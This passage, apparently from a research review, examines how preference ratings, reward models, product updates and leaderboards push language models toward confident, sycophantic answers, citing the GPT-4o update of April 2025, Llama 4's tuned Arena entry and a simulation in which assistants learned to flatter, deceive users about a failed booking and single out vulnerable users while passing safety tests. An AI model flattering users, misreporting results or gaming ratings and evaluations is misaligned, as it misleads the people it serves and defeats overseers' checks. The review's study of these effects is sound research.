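In the same study, ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't show which influenced the other, and raters may have found answers assertive because they were good. Another test in the study makes that more plausible. When crowdworkers saw an answer written for a different request, they rated it as less factual, although the mismatch did not make its claims any less true. Their overall impression of the answer had evidently affected their rating of its factuality.

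Datasets of human choices give a more direct estimate. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed comparisons from Chatbot Arena, from MultiPref, which includes expert and non-expert raters, and from PRISM, which concentrates on controversial topics. For each pair of answers, an AI judge decided which one made more confident statements, or that the trait did not distinguish them. The researchers then calculated

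strength = relevance × κ, with κ = 2 × agreement − 1

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge found one answer more confident. κ measures agreement, or how often people preferred that answer. It is 0 when they chose it half the time and 1 when they always did.

| Dataset | Relevance | κ | Agreement | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 0.22 | 0.29 | 64.5% | 0.06 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.43 | 0.23 | 61.5% | 0.10 |
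| PRISM | 0.44 | 0.22 | 61.0% | 0.10 |

The relevance of 0.44 for PRISM means that the answers differed in confidence in 44 per cent of pairs, whichever one people chose. When the answers differed, people preferred the more confident one 61 to 65 per cent of the time.

Raters' preferences on many traits differ between datasets, but of the 40 traits that Findeis and colleagues measured, confidence had the most consistent κ. Preferences about admitted uncertainty varied more. Chatbot Arena users chose the answer that acknowledged more uncertainty or more of its own limitations 41 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in PRISM and 53 per cent in MultiPref (all calculated from κ).

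People may have preferred the more confident answers for their correctness, length or structure rather than their confidence. In the Chatbot Arena data, the answers that the judge considered more factually correct also tended to be more confident, longer and better structured. Confidence is also hard to label. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs by hand, and when both thought that confidence distinguished the answers, they agreed on which was more confident only 67 per cent of the time. Random labelling mistakes would make the measured preference weaker than the real one.

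An earlier study suggests that raters mainly dislike expressions of doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and for hedges, such as "I'm not sure". Hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of preferred answers and 5.02 per cent of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly less common in preferred answers (2.72 per cent) than in rejected ones (2.95 per cent). Raters chose plain statements, with neither kind of phrase, somewhat more often than statements with either.

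An answer can sound confident without any phrase of certainty, so this result may be compatible with the later finding that people prefer confident answers. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people a trivia question and only the opening words of an assistant's answer, then asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on explicit claims of certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time. A model can therefore become more assertive to readers simply by leaving out hedges.

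### A preference for less human-like answers

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, report a result that might seem to count against a taste for assertiveness. They found that people prefer answers with a less human-like tone. Their measure uses GPT-2, an early language model, to compare how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" with how probable it is after "It said":

human-like tone = log(P(text after "He said" or "She said") / P(text after "It said"))

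Preferred answers scored lower for human-likeness in all five preference datasets the researchers examined, although one of these, UltraFeedback, records GPT-4's choices rather than people's. The difference was largest in PRISM, at about 4 per cent. For greetings, preferred answers were slightly more human-like, but the difference was not statistically significant.

However, a less human-like answer can be more assertive. One of Cheng and colleagues' examples of low human-like tone is "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe." A more human-like version is "Maybe it's Lilongwe?" Anyone who prefers the first is also choosing the more confident answer. Preferred answers also scored higher on a measure of social status, which compares how well a text fits after verbs such as "commanded" with how well it fits after verbs such as "pleaded".

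The result is therefore evidence against the idea that raters generally want a chatbot that expresses feelings and makes small talk, but not against the idea that they prefer confidence. Raters' preferences may still limit one kind of assertiveness, since Cheng and colleagues suggest that on topics such as religion and politics, people would rather have an impersonal answer than one in which the assistant asserts its own opinion.

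### What reward models learn

Reward models seem to amplify people's mild dislike of hedging. Zhou and colleagues gave an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one more than 99 per cent of the time, a far stronger preference than people's actual choices show. The test may exaggerate the effect, because the scored texts stopped before giving an answer, whereas people normally rate complete answers.

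Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took complete answers from a test set for reward models and added a line stating a random level of confidence, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3. When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently gave the higher score to the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was good or bad. When a bad answer had the high number and a good one the low number, the reward models scored the bad answer above the good one much more often than they did without the numbers.

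The two copies were otherwise identical, so differences in length, layout or content can't explain the result. However, the test used numerical statements of confidence, which assistants rarely make in ordinary conversation and which are rare in preference datasets. It does not measure how strongly the same models favour a confident tone. Fein and colleagues also found a bias related to overconfidence, so the problem is not limited to the models in this experiment. As with sycophancy, training on such scores makes confident wording more common only if that wording is overrepresented among the model's high-scoring answers.

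### Models before and after training on ratings

Hosking and colleagues based their claim about RLHF on a comparison of finished models. Among answers that crowdworkers rated equally good, those from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, were more assertive than those from the 52-billion-parameter version of Command. They inferred that RLHF may have increased Llama's assertiveness more than its quality, and called the evidence preliminary.

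That caution is justified because the models come from different companies and differ in size and base model, any of which could affect tone. Cohere had also trained Command on preference ratings, though not with Meta's form of reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't include a model trained without preference ratings. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose model did better in the comparison. Llama also responded more strongly to instructions about tone, which could account for some of its assertive answers. Without such an instruction, it answered the question about sloe gin by warning that making it might be illegal and that some recipes were harmful.

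Zhou and colleagues came closer to a controlled test by comparing three versions of GPT-3. When asked to indicate how sure they were, the base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the version with RLHF did the reverse. Llama 2 showed a similar shift from its base models to its finished assistants, but supervised fine-tuning could also have caused it. The GPT-3 versions may also differ in more than their last stage of training.

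Leng and colleagues asked two pairs of open models multiple-choice questions and had each model state its confidence from 0 to 10. One pair was a Llama 3 model before and after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. The other was Tülu 2 before and after DPO. In both pairs, the earlier model used a wide range of confidence levels and the later one mostly used the highest. This is reasonable evidence that training on preferences can increase stated confidence, at least in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

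### Whether confidence rises faster than accuracy

An increase in confidence is harmless if accuracy rises as much. Leng and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy using expected calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 80 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 60 right, then gives 20 answers with 50 per cent confidence and gets 10 right. The gaps are 15 points and zero. The first group contains 80 per cent of the answers, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 15, or 12 points.

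Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. They tested two models on six sets of questions, with both direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. For Llama 3 8B, PPO reduced the calibration error in 9 of the 12 cases. For Mistral 7B with direct answers, the error rose in 5 of the 6 cases, but by less than 2 points.

Separating confidence from accuracy makes the Llama results clearer. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives the average confidence. The table does this for three of the cases, assuming the model was overconfident throughout.

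| Test of Llama 3 8B | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, with reasoning | Before PPO | 54.8% | 43.7 | 98.5% |
| | After PPO | 73.9% | 25.7 | 99.6% |
| Common-sense questions, direct | Before PPO | 71.8% | 20.8 | 92.6% |
| | After PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 | 93.7% |
| School mathematics, direct | Before PPO | 12.2% | 86.1 | 98.3% |
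| | After PPO | 11.0% | 88.4 | 99.4% |

Training on ratings raised the implied confidence in all 12 Llama cases, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. In nine of them, accuracy rose by more, so the calibration error fell and the model did not become more overconfident.

Most of the overconfidence was there before PPO, when the model had only had supervised fine-tuning. When it answered the mathematics problems directly, it got only 12 per cent right, yet its implied confidence was 98 per cent. Ratings therefore can't be the sole cause of such a gap.

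Standard PPO was also a weak test of the reward model's bias, because none of its training prompts asked for a confidence score. In a second run, Leng and colleagues added this request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts, keeping the same starting model and biased reward model. On the common-sense questions, implied confidence reached 99.7 per cent, while accuracy was 77.5 per cent. The calibration error was 22.2 points, compared with 17.3 after standard PPO.

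After the second run, the model's stated confidence was also almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one (counting ties as half), was 0.58 after standard PPO and 0.51 after the second run, where 0.50 means no information. This comparison is the most direct evidence that one round of training can amplify confidence beyond what accuracy justifies. However, it concerns confidence scores in a small model, and the effect on ordinary wording could be smaller.

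### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

The same kind of training can reduce overconfidence if developers change what it rewards. Leng and colleagues tried two methods. In one, they gave the reward model extra training in which a good answer scored higher with high stated confidence and a bad answer scored higher with low confidence. In the other, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its scores during PPO:

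adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 1. An answer with a score of 3 gets 4.6 if the model states 90 per cent confidence and 1.4 if it states 10 per cent. An answer with a score of −1 gets −2.6 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.6 at 10 per cent. Stating high confidence therefore raises the score only when the answer scores above the running average.

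With this adjustment, the calibration error on the common-sense questions fell to 4.6 points, while accuracy was about the same as in the other runs, at 77.0 per cent. Scores on a test of conversation fell only slightly, from 8.00 with standard PPO to 7.87. The method does not need correct answers for training, but it relies on the reward model to score good answers highly. It helped little on mathematics problems answered directly, where the model was weakest and the calibration error was still 80 points.

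A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 77 per cent of the time could reach an error of zero by stating 77 per cent confidence every time. AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was still 0.58 on the common-sense questions after the adjustment, no better than with standard PPO. The method made the model less overconfident on average, but gave users hardly any more help in deciding which answers to check.

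Hedges can help people who learn how reliable they are. Zhou and colleagues had people play a 50-round game in which they gained a point for relying on an assistant's answer if it was correct, lost one if it was wrong, and scored nothing if they looked the answer up instead. After each round they found out whether they had decided well. When the assistant expressed certainty only about correct answers and doubt only about wrong ones, most players followed these signals almost perfectly after about 20 rounds.

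Another group saw five confidently worded wrong answers early in the game. Even after the assistant's wording became reliable, they decided correctly only 86 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for people who had seen five correct answers worded with unnecessary doubt. Each group had only 25 people, but the result suggests that ratings could improve if raters found out which answers were right. They might then come to value appropriate hedging, which they have little reason to do when they judge an answer as soon as they read it.

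### Confident wording in newer models

Findeis and colleagues also compared the confidence of ten models from three developers. Each model answered 500 English prompts, and AI judges compared its answers with those of GPT-4o. A positive score means the model tended to make more confident statements than GPT-4o. The researchers used two judges to check whether either favoured models from its own family.

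| Model | Score from Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score from Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.13 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | −0.12 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.48 | 0.27 |

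Claude is the only family in which both judges found an overall increase in confidence, though the last Claude model is from the larger Opus line and the others are Sonnet models. The judges disagreed about whether GPT-5 Chat and GPT-5.1 Chat were more or less confident than GPT-4o. Both found the Gemini models more confident than GPT-4o, but one judge's scores fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro and the other's rose. These results do not support a common trend towards greater assertiveness, and they don't cover the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

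The later Claude models' more confident wording may have been justified, since both judges also found them more factually correct than the earlier ones. But the judges had no answer key, and checking calibration requires questions with known answers. Zhou and colleagues used such questions and found that 47 per cent of answers with expressions of certainty were wrong. They tested models available in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the figure can't be applied to current ones.

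### What repeated rounds might do

None of these experiments followed a model through several rounds of ratings and training, and an effect seen in one round won't necessarily continue at the same rate. In the second PPO run, the model's implied confidence was already 99.7 per cent on the common-sense questions, which left almost no room for another increase. Similarly, once a model has stopped hedging, raters no longer see hedged answers to reject, so their dislike of doubt can't reduce hedging any further.

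Crowdworkers miss more factual errors in assertive texts, so their ratings might penalise falsehoods less once a model becomes more assertive. If a developer used those ratings for the next round of training, the model could continue to lose accuracy even after it stopped sounding more confident. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, but the researchers did not train a model on the ratings they collected.

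A test could repeat the training over several rounds in two parallel runs, one with ordinary raters and one with raters who could see the correct answers. If errors accumulated only in the run with ordinary raters, the likely cause would be that those raters failed to notice them.

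## User ratings, leaderboards and product updates as feedback loops

Ordinary product development resembles a series of training rounds. A company releases a model and collects users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between two answers, and data on how often they return. It can then use this information to train the next version or to choose between candidates for release, so users' reactions to one version influence the next.

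### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

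OpenAI first explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in some form, but the April update added a new reward signal based on them. The update also included more recent data and changes to memory.

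Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in how reward signals are weighted can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If clicks make up 20 per cent of the total score, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training favours flattery even though users' tastes haven't changed.

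It is uncertain how much the clicks contributed in April. OpenAI wrote that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new signal. The company had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI used users' reactions twice, first as a training reward and then as evidence in favour of the launch. Before a release, it runs a small A/B test, giving some users the new version while others keep the old one. It then compares the two groups' clicks, choices between answers and patterns of use. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups would probably do well on such a test even if its answers had become less honest, so the good result was not an independent check.

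OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the ones it used to decide whether to launch the model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone. OpenAI launched it anyway because users in the A/B test liked it, a decision the company later described as "the wrong call".

The problem became clear after two days of wider use. OpenAI's monitoring during that time included user feedback, so users' reactions probably contributed to both the fault and its discovery. A user's rating of one pleasant answer doesn't reliably predict what they will think after days of constant praise. OpenAI similarly admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

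### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

Krishna and colleagues recount that OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and that users then made the opposite complaint, finding the new model colder and more mechanical. GPT-4o must have remained available in some form, because OpenAI published a notice in 2026 about retiring it from ChatGPT.

Krishna and colleagues measured part of this change with their 144-trait test, in which a model chooses between two named traits. The table shows where four traits ranked in GPT-4o and in GPT-5.1, a successor to GPT-5. Rank 1 is the trait the model expressed most.

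| Trait | Rank in GPT-4o | Rank in GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 9 | 1 |
| Patient | 79 | 17 |
| Poetic | 29 | 124 |
| Mystical | 111 | 136 |

"Poetic" fell further than any other trait. "Enthusiastic" fell 47 places and "idealistic" fell 62, while "conservative" rose 61. The two models probably share a base model, so later training is the most likely cause. In OpenAI's own tests, which Krishna and colleagues cite, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent with GPT-5.

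A developer can therefore change an assistant's manner greatly between releases, and can choose to reverse a drift. The rankings don't measure how far OpenAI reversed the drift of April 2025, because Krishna and colleagues did not test the withdrawn update. A less poetic assistant may also be no more honest, since it can still endorse a false belief in a neatly formatted list. The fall in OpenAI's sycophancy figure is more relevant, though it comes from the company's own test.

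### Whether people prefer models that flatter them

The result of OpenAI's A/B test is what one would expect from controlled experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum. In each dispute, the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read an answer that either endorsed or criticised the poster's behaviour.

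The first experiment also varied whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement, compared with criticism, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Participant's rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chat |
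|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, but they did not reject criticism. In the live chat the gain was 9 per cent, so the critical assistant must still have scored about 5 out of 7. Participants gave an answer higher ratings when they believed a person had written it, but this belief didn't significantly change how much endorsement affected their judgements of the dispute.

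The experiments also gave some evidence of people's behaviour, beyond their ratings. In the imagined disputes, participants wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an endorsement.

The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the experiments had no neutral assistant. For the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants might have disliked an assistant that condemned them whatever they told it, and a fair-minded one might have scored as well as the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition, but found that people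 often took neutral answers as approval.

The last row of the table records people's intention to return to the assistant, because the experiments gave them no chance to do so. If people act on that intention, flattery could affect a developer's decisions through usage figures as well as ratings. People who enjoy being endorsed would also use the assistant more, and might then supply a larger share of the next round of ratings.

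### Several rounds with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the whole feedback loop repeatedly, with language models playing the users. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the simulated users talked with the assistant and rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on the best and worst conversations. They used the resulting model in the next round. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a good or bad label for each answer, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

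The researchers designed four settings in which an honest answer could earn a worse rating than a harmful one.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful desire | Encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
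| Advice about a risky action | The user trying it and enjoying it | Leave out the bad consequences |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The researchers stopped training when the ratings levelled off. Ratings would level off if k were below 1 in the earlier toy equation, but they would also do so at any k once they reached their maximum.

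In a second version of the therapy setting, most simulated users gave sensible feedback and only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2 per cent of users, the assistant learned to identify them from hints in their background, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot. It gave them harmful encouragement and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who checked only averages across all users could miss the problem, because those averages would hardly change.

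Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original model. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little but improved the models' scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though in some settings the models then learned subtler forms of manipulation.

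These results show that a repeated loop can make a safe model manipulative, but not that commercial loops do. The researchers chose feedback that rewarded harm, and they describe the setting with risky actions as unrealistic. User ratings were the only reward in the basic experiment, whereas OpenAI combines them with other signals. The experiment most resembles a commercial loop where those other signals have become too weak to matter. The model is small and dates from 2024, and newer models might be harder to corrupt or better at finding out what pleases a particular user.

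### A leaderboard as a common target

Voters on a public leaderboard can influence many companies, rather than only the one whose product they use. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, a visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, so beating a strong model counts for more than beating a weak one. A high position brings publicity, which gives companies a reason to find out what voters like.

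In April 2025, Meta openly entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on the LMArena leaderboard, where it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* (Digital Watch) reports that users noticed, after the official version's release, that it lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers. In a statement reproduced on software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference.

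Arena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd according to a user's post quoted in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The gap between second and 32nd suggests that tuning for voters can greatly affect a model's rank, although the two versions may also have differed in ability. The version voters had liked was not the one people could download, so in this case the leaderboard influenced a special entry more than the product.

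### Choosing among private versions

A company can also adapt to voters without further training by testing several versions of a model and releasing the most popular. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested between January and March 2025. The companies could withdraw versions without publishing their scores. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

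Part of the advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that margin is a 95 per cent interval, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. The researchers also simulated versions that differ in quality, but the size of the gain is unclear because they give it as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

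Luck distorts a ranking without changing how assistants behave. Responding to the study, Arena argued that the bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. It promised to let every company test several versions. If a company tested more than 10 at once, Arena would mark the resulting score as provisional until the model received another 2,000 votes.

The other part of the advantage comes from real differences between versions, and fresh votes do not remove it. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, though some of that gap could also be luck. A company that sees such scores can release the version voters prefer. If the versions differ mainly in tone, voters have in effect chosen the product's tone. Willison objected that letting companies hide their other scores encourages them to game the system, and criticised Arena's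 first replies for avoiding this point.

The leaderboard also supplies training data, because companies that provide their models through their own APIs can record the requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent. To test how much such data help, they fine-tuned models with a fixed training budget. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Performance on other tasks improved little. The experiment shows how much a company could gain from the data, but not which companies have trained on them.

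### Adjusting scores for style

Arena's operators have tried to weaken the incentive to please voters with presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe style control, which estimates how much voters reward style and removes that amount from each model's score. With length as the only feature, the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

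gap = q(A) − q(B) + g·z, with

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here q is a model's strength after the adjustment, and g is the advantage voters give longer answers. The site estimates both from the votes. The difference in length is divided by the total length, so z is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. If two models are equally strong and g is 1, an answer twice as long as the other wins 58 per cent of the time. The full version, which also rescales z, has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists.

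Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The experimental Llama 4 fell from second to fifth, according to The Decoder. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that a longer answer may also be a better one, so the adjustment can remove some of the effect of quality along with that of padding.

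The first version of style control also did not adjust for tone. In 2025 Arena had a Gemini model classify the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent. When the site also adjusted for tone and emojis, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. Voters may have been responding to whether the assistant did what they asked rather than to its cheerfulness, because an assistant that has just refused a request or failed at it rarely sounds cheerful. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, which varied warmth at random, a warmer style had no significant effect on rated quality.

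Other leaderboards make similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking from September 2025 that accounts for length, formatting and loading time. These methods change the published ranking but not the votes, so a developer that trains on the votes can still teach its model to be long-winded. A small number of biased votes might be enough, since Zhang and colleagues found in *From Lists to Emojis* that biased examples making up less than 1 per cent of the data introduced a significant bias.

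### What developers have promised

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training. Before a launch, it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. It also promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

The commitment to block launches addresses the April failure most directly, because good user ratings would no longer be enough to justify a launch. But it depends on tests that can detect the problem, and Williams and colleagues' manipulative models often passed such tests. Long-term satisfaction may be a weaker safeguard, because people may stay satisfied with flattery they don't recognise. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering assistant as objective or honest. OpenAI also planned to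 offer a choice of personalities, which would make the default matter less but could let users choose a more flattering one.

These promises date from 2025, and current practice is harder to establish. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests in 2026 found large differences in sycophancy between models, but measured behaviour, not training methods. A low rate of sycophancy could come from careful testing before release or from giving users' clicks little weight. Leaderboards remain part of the incentive, since Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models added as recently as October 2026. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, restricts the ranking to generally available models, which should prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode.

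### Whether the loop has repeated in public

The GPT-4o update comes closest to a complete feedback loop. Users' ratings of ChatGPT helped to train a new version, which was more sycophantic than the one before. Reactions to that version led OpenAI to withdraw it, so there was no second round in which sycophancy could grow further. The complaints about GPT-5 don't count as a second round, because they followed a change that made the model less sycophantic.

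The Llama 4 case involved a single step of tuning for voters, which the later public version did not continue. Arena remarked that recent models seem more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, which would be consistent with a feedback loop running over several generations of models. But Arena did not publish measurements across those generations or connect them to training on votes. Only the simulation by Williams and colleagues follows a trait through repeated rounds, and nobody intervened in it as OpenAI did.

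Public cases therefore support a single round of amplification followed by correction, not a repeating loop. They may also understate the risk, because the April change was large and sudden enough for people to notice within days. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each of five updates raised inappropriate agreement by 2 percentage points, and a developer's tests flagged only rises of at least 5 points over the previous version, agreement could rise by 10 points without a warning. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well as its predecessor would detect this drift by the third update.

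## Loops through published text and repeated conversation

A model's answers can also reach later models without anyone rating them. People publish text that a model wrote or edited, and some start using its words themselves. Developers who collect web pages to train the next base model then also collect some of the earlier model's habits. Within a conversation the loop is much shorter, because the model reads its own earlier replies before it writes the next one.

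### How rewriting reduces variety

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) examined more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. In one experiment, they took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had three models rephrase them or correct their grammar. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and calculated the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the mean. A lower variance means the texts are more similar in complexity.

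| Version of the texts | Variance, research abstracts | Variance, Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0090 | 0.0091 |
| Gemini Pro, rephrased | 0.0071 | 0.0076 |
| Gemini Pro, grammar corrected | 0.0074 | 0.0069 |
| GPT-3.5, rephrased | 0.0070 | 0.0063 |
| GPT-3.5, grammar corrected | 0.0071 | 0.0068 |
| Llama 3 70B, rephrased | 0.0064 | 0.0045 |
| Llama 3 70B, grammar corrected | 0.0111 | 0.0069 |

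Sourati and colleagues summarise the reductions as 21 to 50 per cent. The variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases, though one of those falls (Gemini's rephrasing of Reddit stories) could be due to chance. It rose by 23 per cent when Llama corrected the abstracts. Percentage falls in variance also look larger than the change a reader would notice, because halving the variance shrinks the typical distance from the mean by only 29 per cent.

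Rewriting also moved texts in a common direction. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict authors' traits from their writing. The classifiers were about 6 percentage points less accurate on rewritten texts, and their predictions shifted towards older, politically liberal and less empathic authors. These measures don't cover confidence or flattery.

The researchers tracked the monthly variance in Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts to see whether published writing had changed in the same way. Variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. The decline in abstracts had started earlier but became almost three times as steep. The estimated share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict later variance for Reddit and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used 20 earlier months to predict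 each month in a series of only 83.

These collections mix text that models wrote with text that people wrote. A fall in variety could therefore come entirely from pasted model answers, without any change in how people write.

### Words that people pick up

Unscripted speech avoids this problem because speakers can't paste in a model's wording. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes to track the words that GPT models tend to add when they edit human texts. To estimate how often people would have used each word without ChatGPT, the study combined the frequencies of other words that GPT models neither favour nor avoid and that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

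In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more episodes than expected 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common and eight less common, but only 13 of the rises and two of the falls were statistically clear. The researchers repeated the analysis with earlier, false release dates and found no similar rise, so a general drift in vocabulary is an unlikely explanation.

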